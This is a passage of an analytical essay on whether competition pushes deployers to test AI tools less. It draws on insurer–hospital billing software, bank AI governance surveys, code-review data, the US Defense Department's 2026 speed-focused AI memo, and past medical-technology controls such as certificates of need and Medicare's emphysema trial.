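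An insurer and a hospital compete over the same payment, so whatever one gains the other loses. Two hospitals competing for patients are instead trying to attract people who cannot see how well either hospital tested its AI. In an invented example, a hospital bills an insurer 1,000 a month. It spends 5 on medical coding software that raises the bill to 1,050, and the insurer spends 5 on software that cuts 50 from it. The payment returns to 1,000 and each side is 5 worse off. Neither can safely stop alone, because a hospital without the software would receive 950 and an insurer without it would pay 1,050.

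Insurers and hospitals also have a reason to check each other's AI tools, because an insurer gains by finding exaggerated bills and a hospital gains by finding wrongful denials. Each side can therefore find errors in the other's tool that its owner never looked for. A hospital gains little, by contrast, from examining a neighbouring hospital's sepsis model.

How often a hospital appeals against denied claims depends on what an appeal costs. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appeals cost about half as much as the revenue that insurers had denied. If that ratio held for every claim, a hospital refused a payment of 100 would have to spend 50 on an appeal, and would appeal only if it thought its chance of winning was above 50%. An insurer's software could then wrongly reject many claims that the hospital never appealed. If AI cut the cost of an appeal to 10, the hospital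 would appeal whenever it thought its chance was above 10%. That would expose more of the insurer's mistakes, but many of the extra appeals would deserve to fail.

The 2026 evidence is consistent with this, but it is mostly testimony. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) draws on a workshop that January for leaders of hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies, who spoke on condition that they not be quoted by name. Organisations reported more transactions and higher costs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs*.

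Estimates of the sums involved come from interested parties. UnitedHealth Group, which owns a large insurer, expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA Healthcare expects about $400 million, partly from automating its billing. Blue Cross Blue Shield, a federation of insurers, estimates that hospitals' use of AI for coding may have added more than $2 billion to spending on claims. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* gives all three figures. None of the figures separates correct payments from incorrect ones.

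The limited evidence on how insurers check their own AI is worrying. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making* reports that many insurers do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias, and that many have no governance arrangements that would hold anyone accountable. The Stanford researchers attribute the rapid uptake of AI to insurers' hope of saving labour and reducing errors, but fear that cheaper reviews could magnify a process that already produced wrongful denials. They call the situation an arms race, but their finding about checking does not come from comparing insurers under more and less pressure.

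An insurer has a motive to check its denials loosely even without an arms race. A wrongful denial saves it money unless someone appeals, and the patient or hospital bears the loss. Patients have brought class actions alleging that national insurers used algorithms to deny claims wrongly. Hospitals and doctors report that private insurers initially deny 14% to 17% of claims, compared with 8% for Traditional Medicare. But private insurers restricted payment more tightly long before they had AI, so the gap is weak evidence about the software's effect.

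The contest could also lead hospitals to compete with one another. TechTarget reports that insurers have responded to AI-assisted billing by cutting rates, and *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) reports that they have also downcoded claims, which means paying for a cheaper category of visit than the hospital billed. If an insurer cuts rates for all hospitals, even one that codes cautiously loses money, and it may buy the same software to win the money back. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

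In Medicare Advantage, an insurer may not object when a hospital's notes list more diagnoses. The government pays private insurers for each member, and more for sicker members, so the insurer, like the hospital, can gain from the extra diagnoses. When both benefit, only the government has a reason to question the notes.

### Banks and other financial companies

Banks compete for the same customers. *Beware the gap*, an October 2024 report by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's financial conduct regulator, reviewed how 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms governed 624 uses of AI. About 60% of the firms planned to use more AI within a year, yet nearly half had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards customers. In a survey published the following month by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms said they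 only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought models from other companies.

These reviews find that controls lag behind use, as they would in an adoption race. But a firm with no rivals could also be slow to write a policy, or could rely on a supplier's model that it cannot inspect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need something like the records of rejected applications used to study mortgage lending, but banks don't publish records of the models they tested and rejected.

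Companies' public statements are an unreliable guide to how they handle AI risk. In 2025 an advisory committee to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, called American companies' disclosures about AI risk "uneven and inconsistent". *Unmitigated?* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, cites that judgement and is the most systematic check on it. They collected 539 annual reports and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. A language model did the first sorting, and people reviewed every classification.

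Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Experts had rated finance as one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, but the 21 financial companies in the group acknowledged an average of 2.9 of the 24 risks, the same as the group as a whole. Companies in the information sector acknowledged 7.1. Seventy-one of the 100 companies mentioned some action to reduce risk, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to tell which risk it addressed. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the results.

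One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", which none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 0.9%, based on one smaller company weighted to represent nine. In a separate survey of 272 specialists, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), respondents rated competitive dynamics and dangerous AI capabilities as the most severe risks, both at 3.49 on a five-point scale.

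The contrast is less striking than it looks, because the definition covers AI developers or states that race to build and deploy systems and so release unsafe ones. A bank that admitted to rushing a chatbot because other banks had one would not fit it well. Companies do write about competition as a threat to their business. A 2025 study of US annual filings, cited by Saeri and colleagues, found that companies mainly discussed legal and competitive concerns about AI. Investors want to know whether a company might lose business, but a company has no comparable reason to tell them that fear of losing business has made it test less. The lack of such admissions is therefore weak evidence about whether competition has reduced testing.

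### Code review at a software company

Software companies keep unusually good records of their checks. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reads the change before it becomes part of the product. The system stores every request, comment and approval. If a change causes trouble, programmers can revert (undo) it, and the system records that too.

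*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses pull request records from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, AI tools wrote about 90% of the requests, according to the company's own labels.

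Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Reviewers could not keep up, and the company filled most of the gap with software that reviews code automatically.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests with any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **Pull requests with a written human comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **Pull requests with an automated review** | about 19% | about 84% |

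The amount of human work rose even though the percentages fell. The number of requests roughly tripled, so the number that a person reviewed more than doubled, and the number with written comments rose by roughly two-thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three requests a month throughout, and approved twice as many as before without comment.

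The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise when individual developers adopted AI. Developers reverted work about 1.4 times as often per person, but their total output had grown 1.8 times. They were also no more likely to follow a change written by AI with a bug fix in the next week or two than with a new feature.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. It is much weaker evidence that the reduced human review was harmless. Programmers revert a change only if someone notices a fault and undoing the change is the easiest fix, so the count misses undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The researchers had no data on outages or defects, and they say they cannot rule out that quality suffered.

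It is also unclear whether the company checked less overall. If automated reviewers catch as much as a hurried colleague would, the product may be safer than before, since 84% of changes pass through an automated reviewer. The study did not test how good these reviewers were. When people did review AI-written changes, the time from first review to merging was about 20% longer than for other changes of the same size by the same author. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of developers, 84.3% of those who used AI frequently said it had not reduced the time they spent on code review.

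He and colleagues do not connect the target to any competitor. They mention that Shopify made AI use a basic expectation of its staff and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt it, so executives may have been watching one another. But a target set by the company's own management was enough to produce more merge requests than its reviewers could keep up with, and a monopolist could have set the same target. The target counted merged requests, not how carefully anyone had read them, so it gave managers no warning as human review declined.

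### The US Defense Department

The US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, says it is in a race. In a memorandum on AI strategy sent to senior leaders on 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes under the heading "Speed Wins" that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. He says the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues what its designers and users intend. The Navy has since repeated Hegseth's reasoning about these risks in its own AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

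In the two-hospital example, this amounts to claiming that s, the loss to a rival, is larger than h, the harm from a faulty launch. When s is larger than h, each side launches without testing. Hegseth estimates neither quantity.

The memorandum puts this claim into practice by requiring the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which will be a main criterion when it buys them. A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth also makes projects within the department compete by having officials rank them each month by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on measures of how much people use a system and what it contributes to missions.

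Hegseth's order to "eliminate blockers" to data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things, has caused particular dispute. On a generous reading, he wants to remove whatever delays testing, as with hiring. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself an obstacle. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* adopts the second reading and objects that oversight used to be the baseline and is now an exception to negotiate. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that the department measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability. That is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asks in the memorandum for measures of impact on missions, but he asks for no measure of error.

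Defenders of fast deployment answer that delay is dangerous too, because soldiers with worse tools than their enemy may die. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Students who defended national AI policy in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* argued that technological inferiority was the greater danger.

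Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of many barriers long overdue. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a military network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the developer has replaced the model. They would allow faster certification, but would not relax the separate test of whether the system does what its vendor claims. They think the department lacks the staff and methods to run such tests and relies on vendors' benchmarks. In 2024 Maven, the military's system for finding objects in images, identified them correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and no newer public figure exists. They also argue that skipping tests will slow adoption, because operators avoid tools they do not trust.

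The department once held the same view. Its 2022 plan for responsible AI presented safeguards as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the US Government Accountability Office. Policy has since moved partly back towards testing. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires AI that the military uses to be reliable and controllable, which in practice means testing it before deployment and monitoring it in use, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum does not assign this work to an office or fund it.

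The defence case is the clearest example of a deployer accepting more risk because of a rival, but the shortage of testers also has other causes. In May 2025, eight months before the AI strategy, Hegseth cut the staff of the office that independently tests weapons by roughly half. The responsible AI office lost people to a redundancy scheme and an order to return to the workplace. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that cuts to the testing workforce also affected ordinary weapons, some of which reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Meanwhile, daily users of the department's generative AI platform rose from 80,000 at its launch in December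 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

### How cases come to light

The reason each of these records exists affects what it can prove. The software company gave researchers its data and had unlimited AI budgets, so He and colleagues treat its productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry. A Senate committee requested the review of the Defense Department. Lawsuits over denied claims come from patients who know they were denied and suspect the insurer used an algorithm.

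Databases of AI incidents have a similar problem on a larger scale. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports and uses AI to label them as incidents or hazards. *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy for Military Dominance* (2026) is its entry for Hegseth's strategy, which is listed because it might lead to harm later. Counting entries would therefore mix policy announcements with accidents, and would miss failures that no journalist heard about, such as those of a hospital model that nobody monitors. A deployer that resisted pressure from its rivals and tested properly would not appear either, so the entries cannot show whether competition makes failure more likely.

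A thorough investigation of a single case can at least establish how a failure happened. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force found that operators had no way to question the system when its assumptions stopped holding. The Patriot had been tested for decades, so a rushed launch is an unlikely explanation. More testing before the war might not have saved the aircrew unless it had reproduced the conditions over Iraq.

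## Measures that tried to slow past technology races

US governments and insurers began trying to limit hospitals' purchases in the 1960s. They have since required permits, refused to pay for a treatment outside a trial, and capped hospitals' revenue. Doctors' societies and large employers have relied on advice and published standards. Most of these measures were meant to save money, and very few were meant to test whether a new treatment worked.

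### Permits for large investments

A certificate of need is a state permit that a hospital must obtain before it expands or makes certain large purchases. New York began requiring permits for new hospitals in 1964. In a law signed in 1975, Congress threatened to withhold funds from states without a permit programme. *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a research review funded by the Kentucky Hospital Association, reports that all but three states had a programme within four years. Hellinger (2009) notes that the government never imposed the penalties. Congress dropped the requirement in 1986, but many states have kept their laws. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes the permits, counts 39 states that require one for at least one service.

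*The Impact of Certificate of Need Controls on Hospital Investment* (Salkever and Bice, 1976), an early study, found that permits did not reduce hospitals' total investment. Officials had concentrated on beds, so hospitals added fewer of them and expanded by spending more on new services and equipment. Salkever and Bice warned against simply widening the controls, because officials would struggle to review large numbers of small projects. The same difficulty would arise with AI tools, which are cheaper and more numerous than scanners.

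Pennsylvania abolished its permits in December 1996, which allowed researchers to study what the permits had prevented. In *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2009) examined coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked artery. The number of hospitals offering it rose from 43 in 1996 to 63 in 2003. Cutler and colleagues compared Pennsylvania with New York and New Jersey, which kept their permits, and attributed between 10 and 16 of the 23 new programmes to the repeal.

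But the number of operations did not rise. Each additional operation at a new programme went with 1.72 fewer at the established hospitals in the same region, possibly because those hospitals switched some patients to angioplasty. The permits had therefore prevented new programmes from taking patients from established hospitals, but they had also protected hospitals from competing for the best surgeons. After the repeal, the tenth of surgeons with the lowest death rates gained patients at the expense of average surgeons. In regions where new programmes had up to 10% of the operations, a top surgeon's market share rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to an average surgeon's, a large change given that the typical top surgeon had a share of 4.9%.

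Cutler and colleagues estimated that this shift saved about 11 lives a year. If each survivor lived eight more years at 90% of full health, the gain would be 79 healthy years a year. Setting up 10 to 20 programmes cost between $120 million and $280 million. Spread over 15 years, that is $101,000 to $236,000 for each healthy year gained, close to the usual estimates of what such a year is worth. They concluded that the repeal made society neither better nor worse off.

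The case is a poor guide to new technology for two reasons. Surgeons had been doing bypass operations for about thirty years, so the operation's effectiveness was already known. Pennsylvania also published death rates for the operation, which probably helped new programmes identify good surgeons.

Ho, Ku‐Goto and Jollis (2009) studied more states, using Medicare records from 1989 to 2002. In states that dropped their permit requirements, more hospitals offered bypass surgery and angioplasty, each hospital performed fewer procedures, and the total number in each state stayed the same. Deaths after bypass surgery fell relative to states that kept permits, though the difference did not last, and deaths after angioplasty did not change. Neither study found that permits had protected heart patients.

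### How hospitals avoided permits

Most states' cost thresholds for certificate-of-need review were too high to cover surgical robots, and some states are raising them further. New York recently raised its threshold for general hospitals from $15 million to $30 million, according to Becker's ASC Review's *5 updates on certificate of need*.

In Missouri the threshold for major equipment was $1 million, low enough to include robots. The state's committee considered requiring hospitals to show that they needed a robot, and *The Time Is Now*, by the law firm Lashly & Baer, advised providers to buy "sooner rather than later". Courtemanche and Garuccio cite studies from the 1970s and 1980s that also found signs that hospitals invested before a new permit law took effect. Announcing a restriction in advance can therefore lead buyers to purchase sooner.

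Permits also failed to slow the spread of intensity-modulated radiotherapy, a shaped-beam X-ray treatment. In *Certificate of Need Regulations and the Diffusion of Intensity-modulated Radiotherapy*, Jacobs, Zhang and colleagues (2012) compared areas with strict and lenient permit rules, using Medicare records of men diagnosed with prostate cancer between 2001 and 2007. Strict and lenient areas were equally likely to acquire the technology, and among the areas that acquired it, the strict ones used it more. Fox News' *Laws don't curb pricey prostate cancer treatments* reports a second study with a similar result for robots.

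Even where a permit is required, a provider can sometimes serve the same patients from somewhere else. Horwitz and Polsky studied magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners along state borders. Counties on the side without permit rules had 6.4 more scanners per million people than the regulated counties across the border. The difference was larger where no major river separated the counties. Other hospitals in regulated states hired mobile scanners, which the rules did not cover, until the state let them buy their own.

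Established hospitals can also use the permit process against newcomers. Courtemanche and Garuccio found that only six of 38 states with permit rules prevent other parties from intervening in an application. Among applications that went through a full review in Kentucky between 2019 and 2023, the state refused 57% of those that somebody opposed and 16% of the rest. Decisions took 10.2 months on average with opposition and 5.4 months without. Hospitals presumably oppose the applications that threaten them most, so opposition may not have caused the whole difference. In West Virginia, officials refused only 4% of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17% because competitors objected.

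These delays do not improve checking, because the dispute is over whether an area needs another provider, not whether the technology works. They may even encourage preemption, because a hospital that gets its permit first can then oppose its rivals' applications.

The effects on patients are mixed. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that permits made no difference to quality, or worsened it, for procedures that only hospitals perform. For procedures also done elsewhere, such as many orthopaedic operations, most estimates favour permits, perhaps because officials turn away unsafe clinics. The best evidence for permits is a study of state borders, which found that they reduced scans of little medical value and had almost no effect on valuable ones. But six states that stopped requiring permits for day-surgery centres gained over 40% more of them per head, and over 90% more in rural areas. Researchers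 found no sign that this closed rural hospitals, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out that closures had doubled.

Parento (2017) concludes in *Certificate of Need in the Post-Affordable Care Act Era* that research has largely disproved the original case for certificate-of-need laws. That conclusion seems right about costs but less certain about safety.

A state can attach conditions to a permit, as Michigan did when it allowed hospitals without heart surgeons on site to perform planned angioplasty if they followed its rules on quality assurance. *Trends and outcomes of non-primary PCI at sites without cardiac surgery on-site* reports that the number of procedures rose at these hospitals and fell at those with surgeons, while the yearly total stayed stable. Michigan made monitoring a condition of adoption but did not slow adoption.

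### Lung surgery and the trial Medicare required

In the mid-1990s, surgeons revived an operation for severe emphysema, a disease that destroys the lungs' air sacs. The operation, lung volume reduction surgery, removes the most damaged 20% to 35% of the lungs so that the rest can expand. Joel Cooper and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis reported in 1995 that their first 20 patients could breathe out 82% more air in a second than before, and that none had died. Other hospitals quickly began offering the operation. Medicare officials then examined their payment records and found that nearly a quarter of patients had died within a year. Nobody knew whether fewer would have died without surgery, because the patients were so ill to begin with.

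Medicare stopped paying for lung volume reduction surgery around the end of 1995. It then agreed with the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute to pay for the operation only for patients in a randomised trial, the National Emphysema Treatment Trial (NETT). Most people with severe emphysema are old enough for Medicare, and few could afford the surgery themselves, so the operation almost disappeared outside the trial. Joel Cooper and some other surgeons thought it unethical to assign patients at random when they had seen so many improve. Critics also objected that poorer patients had no other way to get the operation.

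Seventeen centres enrolled 1,218 patients between January 1998 and July 2002. All completed an exercise programme, then half had surgery while the rest continued with medical treatment. In 2001 the investigators stopped enrolling people who had extremely poor lung function and either evenly spread emphysema or lungs that absorbed very little gas. Among such patients, 16% of those who had surgery died within 30 days, compared with none of those who received medical treatment.

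The full results came out in 2003. Patients in the two groups died at the same rate overall, but after two years 15% of the surgical group could exercise substantially harder than before, compared with 3% of the medical group. The effect on survival depended on the type of patient. Among people whose damage was mostly in the upper lungs and who could exercise very little, the death rate with surgery was about half the rate without it. Among people with neither feature, excluding high-risk patients, the death rate with surgery was about double the rate without it. As with keyhole surgery for cervical cancer, no single hospital could have found this from its own records.

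In January 2004 Medicare began paying for the operation in patients likely to benefit, and hospitals then performed far fewer than many had expected. Because of the earlier restriction, some people with upper-lung disease went for up to eight years without an operation that would probably have prolonged their lives. But if Medicare had kept paying, surgeons would have continued operating on people whom the surgery was killing.

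In the example of two hospitals and a validation, Medicare's decision lowered s almost to zero, because a hospital could not take patients from a rival by operating outside the trial. It lowered c as well, because Medicare and the institute paid for most of the testing.

### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

At about the same time, hospitals adopted another treatment without such a restriction. Chemotherapy destroys bone marrow, which limits the dose doctors can give. In the 1980s some doctors began removing a breast cancer patient's marrow or blood stem cells, giving a very high dose, and then returning the cells. Early studies compared these women with past patients who had received ordinary chemotherapy. The comparison was misleading because doctors gave the new treatment only to women fit enough to survive it.

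Many insurers refused to pay for high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for breast cancer because they considered it experimental. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, whose insurer, Health Net, had refused to cover her treatment. Other insurers became much less willing to refuse. At least seven states required insurers to cover the transplants, and in 1994 the federal government required the same of its employees' insurers. The treatment was profitable, and the company Response Technologies set up a chain of centres to provide it. More than 30,000 women had received it before researchers published trials showing that it did not work, according to *False Hope*, a 2007 history by Richard Rettig and colleagues.

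Edward Stadtmauer and colleagues ran one of the main American trials, for women whose cancer had spread. They took seven years, until the end of 1997, to enrol 553 women, and randomised 199 of those who had responded to initial chemotherapy. After three years, 32% of the transplant group and 38% of the group on ordinary chemotherapy were alive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1999 researchers presented five trials, four of which found no benefit. The fifth, by Werner Bezwoda in South Africa, reported a benefit, but investigators found the next year that he had misrepresented his results. Use of the treatment then collapsed. Donald Berry and colleagues later pooled 15 trials of women with earlier-stage cancer and found that transplants delayed relapse but did not significantly prolong life.

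The trials recruited slowly because a woman who wanted a transplant could have one immediately at a nearby hospital, while in a trial she had only about an even chance of getting it. The availability of the treatment delayed the evidence against it, just as the spread of surgical robots later made prostate trials hard to run. Medicare avoided this problem with emphysema because it was the dominant insurer for those patients. Most women who wanted transplants had private insurance, and although some Blue Cross plans offered to pay for women who joined trials, they could not stop other insurers from paying for transplants outside them.

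Competition between hospitals contributed to the spread, but desperate patients, sympathetic juries and hopeful doctors would probably have caused much of it anyway. Still, a single hospital that insisted on a trial would have lost patients to hospitals that did not, as the validating hospital does in the two-hospital example.

### Medicare's later use of studies

Medicare formalised the approach in 2005 under the name coverage with evidence development. Medicare has used it roughly two dozen times, but has rarely repeated the randomised comparison that made the emphysema trial informative. Most of the later studies have been registries, in which hospitals submit data on everyone they treat. Medicare has ended the study requirement for only a handful of treatments, often after many years.

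One registry covered positron emission tomography (PET) scans for types of cancer that Medicare had not previously paid for. Doctors recorded their plans for each patient before and after the scan. Bruce Hillner and colleagues reported in 2008 that, across 22,975 scans, doctors changed their plans in 36.5% of cases. The registry did not follow patients to see whether the new plans were better, so Medicare gave people earlier access to the technology but collected only weak evidence about its benefits.

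Catheter-based replacement of heart valves is a more successful example. Since 2012 Medicare has paid for it only at hospitals that meet staffing and volume requirements and send data on every patient to a national registry. The requirements did not hold adoption back for long, and more than 700 hospitals offered the procedure by 2020. Randomised trials, which the manufacturers ran to get approval, had already shown that it worked. The registry showed how ordinary hospitals performed, which the trials could not. In a 2019 study of 113,662 procedures, Sreekanth Vemulapalli and colleagues found that 3.19% of patients died within 30 days at the hospitals that did the fewest, compared with 2.66% at those that did the most.

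Medicare came closest to repeating the emphysema trial in April 2022, with a new class of Alzheimer's drugs. If the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a drug only for its effect on a laboratory measure, Medicare would pay for it only within a randomised trial. Very few patients received the first such drug, Aduhelm, and its maker abandoned it in 2024. If a drug had shown a benefit to patients, Medicare required only a registry. Patient groups protested that Medicare was denying dying people an approved treatment, while some researchers complained that a registry without a comparison group would reveal little. Both objections have some force, but Medicare at least required stricter studies where the existing evidence was weaker.

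### Hospital budgets that do not grow with patient numbers

Insurers can also reduce the reward for attracting patients. Since 2014 Maryland has fixed almost every general hospital's annual revenue in advance, across all insurers. Suppose a hospital has a budget of $100 million and expects 10,000 admissions, so it charges $10,000 for each. If it attracts another 500 patients, it must cut its charge to about $9,520 to stay within the budget, so it cares for more people that year but earns nothing extra.

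Regulators relax this rule when patients move from one hospital to another, since the second hospital would otherwise treat them without payment. In later budgets, regulators transfer roughly half the usual revenue for those patients to the second hospital. A hospital that takes patients from a rival therefore still gains some revenue, but s is much smaller than under ordinary payment.

An evaluation for the federal government by RTI International found that, over four and a half years, Medicare spent about 4% less on hospital care for Marylanders, and about 3% less on them in total, than it would have if its spending had grown at the same rate as elsewhere. But Eric Roberts and colleagues studied the first two years and found no consistent change in hospital use that they could attribute to the budgets, because Maryland was already on a different path from the places they compared it with.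 The budgets cover hospitals but not independent clinics, so some of the saving may reflect care that moved elsewhere.

Neither group studied whether Maryland's hospitals bought new technology later or tested it better. There is reason to expect an effect on technology that attracts patients, such as surgical robots. But a hospital on a fixed budget keeps whatever it saves, so it would still gain from software that cuts staff costs and from skipping a validation. Removing the reward for taking patients leaves c unchanged.

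Bargaining by insurers had a weaker, mixed effect on surgical robots. *Managed care and the dissemination of robotic prostatectomy* (Zhang, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2014) found that areas where more people belonged to managed care plans, such as HMOs, adopted the robot sooner but then used it less. In 2007 the probability of a robotic operation was 0.52 in areas with many plan members and 0.66 in areas with few. Insurers seem to have limited how often hospitals used the robot without discouraging them from buying it.

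### Volume standards and professional advice

Surgeons and hospitals that frequently perform an operation tend to have better results, so some purchasers of health care have tried to send patients only to those that perform a minimum number. The Leapfrog Group, a coalition of large employers and other purchasers, recommended this for heart procedures until 2003, when it added death rates to its criteria. *Volume-based referral for cardiovascular procedures in the United States* cites one estimate that minimum volumes for bypass surgery and angioplasty would prevent 338 deaths a year in California, and another that they would prevent 1,871 nationwide. Both are projections, not measured results. Both rely on the assumption that high volume causes good results, but a hospital may have high volume because its good results attract patients.

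A volume standard can also intensify a race. If a hospital needs 150 operations a year to keep a service and does 145, the next five patients are worth far more to it than their fees. Some English hospitals that bought robots seem to have been in this position. A standard based on how well a hospital performs would not create the same pressure.

In 2015 three academic health systems, Dartmouth-Hitchcock, Johns Hopkins and the University of Michigan, pledged to stop their own hospitals and surgeons from performing ten kinds of operation unless they performed a minimum number of each. Few others joined, and hospitals that performed too few operations had the most to lose by signing.

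Advice from doctors' societies has had mixed success. It worked quickly against keyhole surgery for cervical cancer, after a trial showed that women were dying. Advice based on a lack of evidence has done much less. In 2013 the American Society for Radiation Oncology told doctors not to recommend proton therapy routinely for prostate cancer outside a trial or registry, yet US hospitals went on building proton centres. In the same year, James Breeden, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, said that no good data showed robotic hysterectomy to be even as good as cheaper keyhole surgery, but surgeons' use of robots kept growing.

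Doctors can make joint research a normal part of care if it gives hospitals something they want. The Children's Oncology Group, a network of more than 200 hospitals, says its members treat over 90% of American children with cancer. A hospital that joins gets access to trials and treatment plans it could not produce alone. Childhood cancers are so rare that no hospital can learn much by itself, which gives even rivals a strong reason to cooperate.

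### Agreements between competitors to wait

Suppose every hospital in a city believes that a tool needs a year of testing, but each fears losing doctors if it alone waits. They could agree that none will launch before the year ends. In the two-hospital example, this would move both hospitals from 8 to 9. In the US, it could also lead to a court case. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could find that an agreement to delay a service does so.

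Safety is a weak defence in US antitrust law for agreements that limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided competition was desirable, so anyone who thought it dangerous in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exemption. In 1986 the Court also ruled against Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which they said protected the quality of care.

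Competitors have also agreed to delay for worse reasons. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, which let all of them introduce the equipment later. The companies settled without admitting guilt. From outside, an agreement to wait for safety tests can look much like an agreement to avoid the cost of improvement, so courts have good reason to be suspicious of both.

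Hospitals can legally cooperate in other ways. They can pay for a study together, publish its results, and recommend voluntary standards. Federal law reduces the damages that registered joint research ventures can face. Antitrust law also allows hospitals to lobby the government to impose the delay on all of them. In 1996 the federal antitrust agencies published guidance on when hospitals could safely share expensive equipment, but they withdrew it in 2023, so cautious lawyers now have less to rely on.

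A hospital can still decide on its own to wait. In July 2021, soon after the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm was approved, Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai in New York said they would not give it to patients, citing poor evidence. Both were prominent enough to risk losing a few patients. A small hospital with a strong competitor would find such a decision much harder.

### Delay, evidence and evasion

| Measure | Effect on adoption | Evidence it produced | Ways round it |
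|---|---|---|---|
| **Certificate of need** | Fewer hospitals offering heart surgery, but little effect on robots | None on whether the technology worked | Cheaper equipment, mobile scanners, sites across a state border |
| **Payment only within a randomised trial (NETT)** | Almost stopped the operation outside the trial | A clear answer for each type of patient | Very few, mainly paying privately |
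| **Payment with a registry** | Little delay | Data on use and results, usually without a comparison group | Little need to avoid it |
| **Global budgets** | Nobody has measured it | None on whether the technology worked | Moving care out of hospitals |
| **Volume standards and professional advice** | Small, except after a trial had shown harm | None directly | Ignoring them |

The emphysema trial is the only case in which a measure both held back a treatment and established whom it helped. Its success depended on Medicare being the main insurer for these patients and on a public institute being ready to run the trial. The trial also had a definite end, whereas a permit rule can delay a purchase for years without anyone learning more about the technology. In the breast cancer case, researchers were capable and insurers wanted evidence, but this was not enough because courts and legislatures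 forced insurers to pay for the treatment outside the trials.

None of these measures shows that slowing a race makes hospitals voluntarily test new technology more carefully. Hospitals in the emphysema trial collected good evidence, and those in the heart valve registry submitted data, because Medicare would not pay them otherwise. There is no record of better testing where permits only reduced the number of competitors.

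Medicare could restrict lung surgery because each operation produced a separate bill. Hospitals seldom bill separately for a sepsis score or an AI scribe's note, so an insurer usually has no separate payment to withhold. It would have to attach conditions to its payment for the visit or hospital stay. Most AI tools also cost far less than the permit thresholds that surgical robots escaped.

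## Rules and shared checks for AI deployers today

US law requires much more of the companies that sell AI to hospitals than of the hospitals that use it. As of December 2026, the main federal duty on hospitals concerns discrimination. The most complete instructions for checking a tool come from a private accreditor and are voluntary. The European Union (EU) has passed legal duties for deployers but postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

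### Tools inside and outside FDA review

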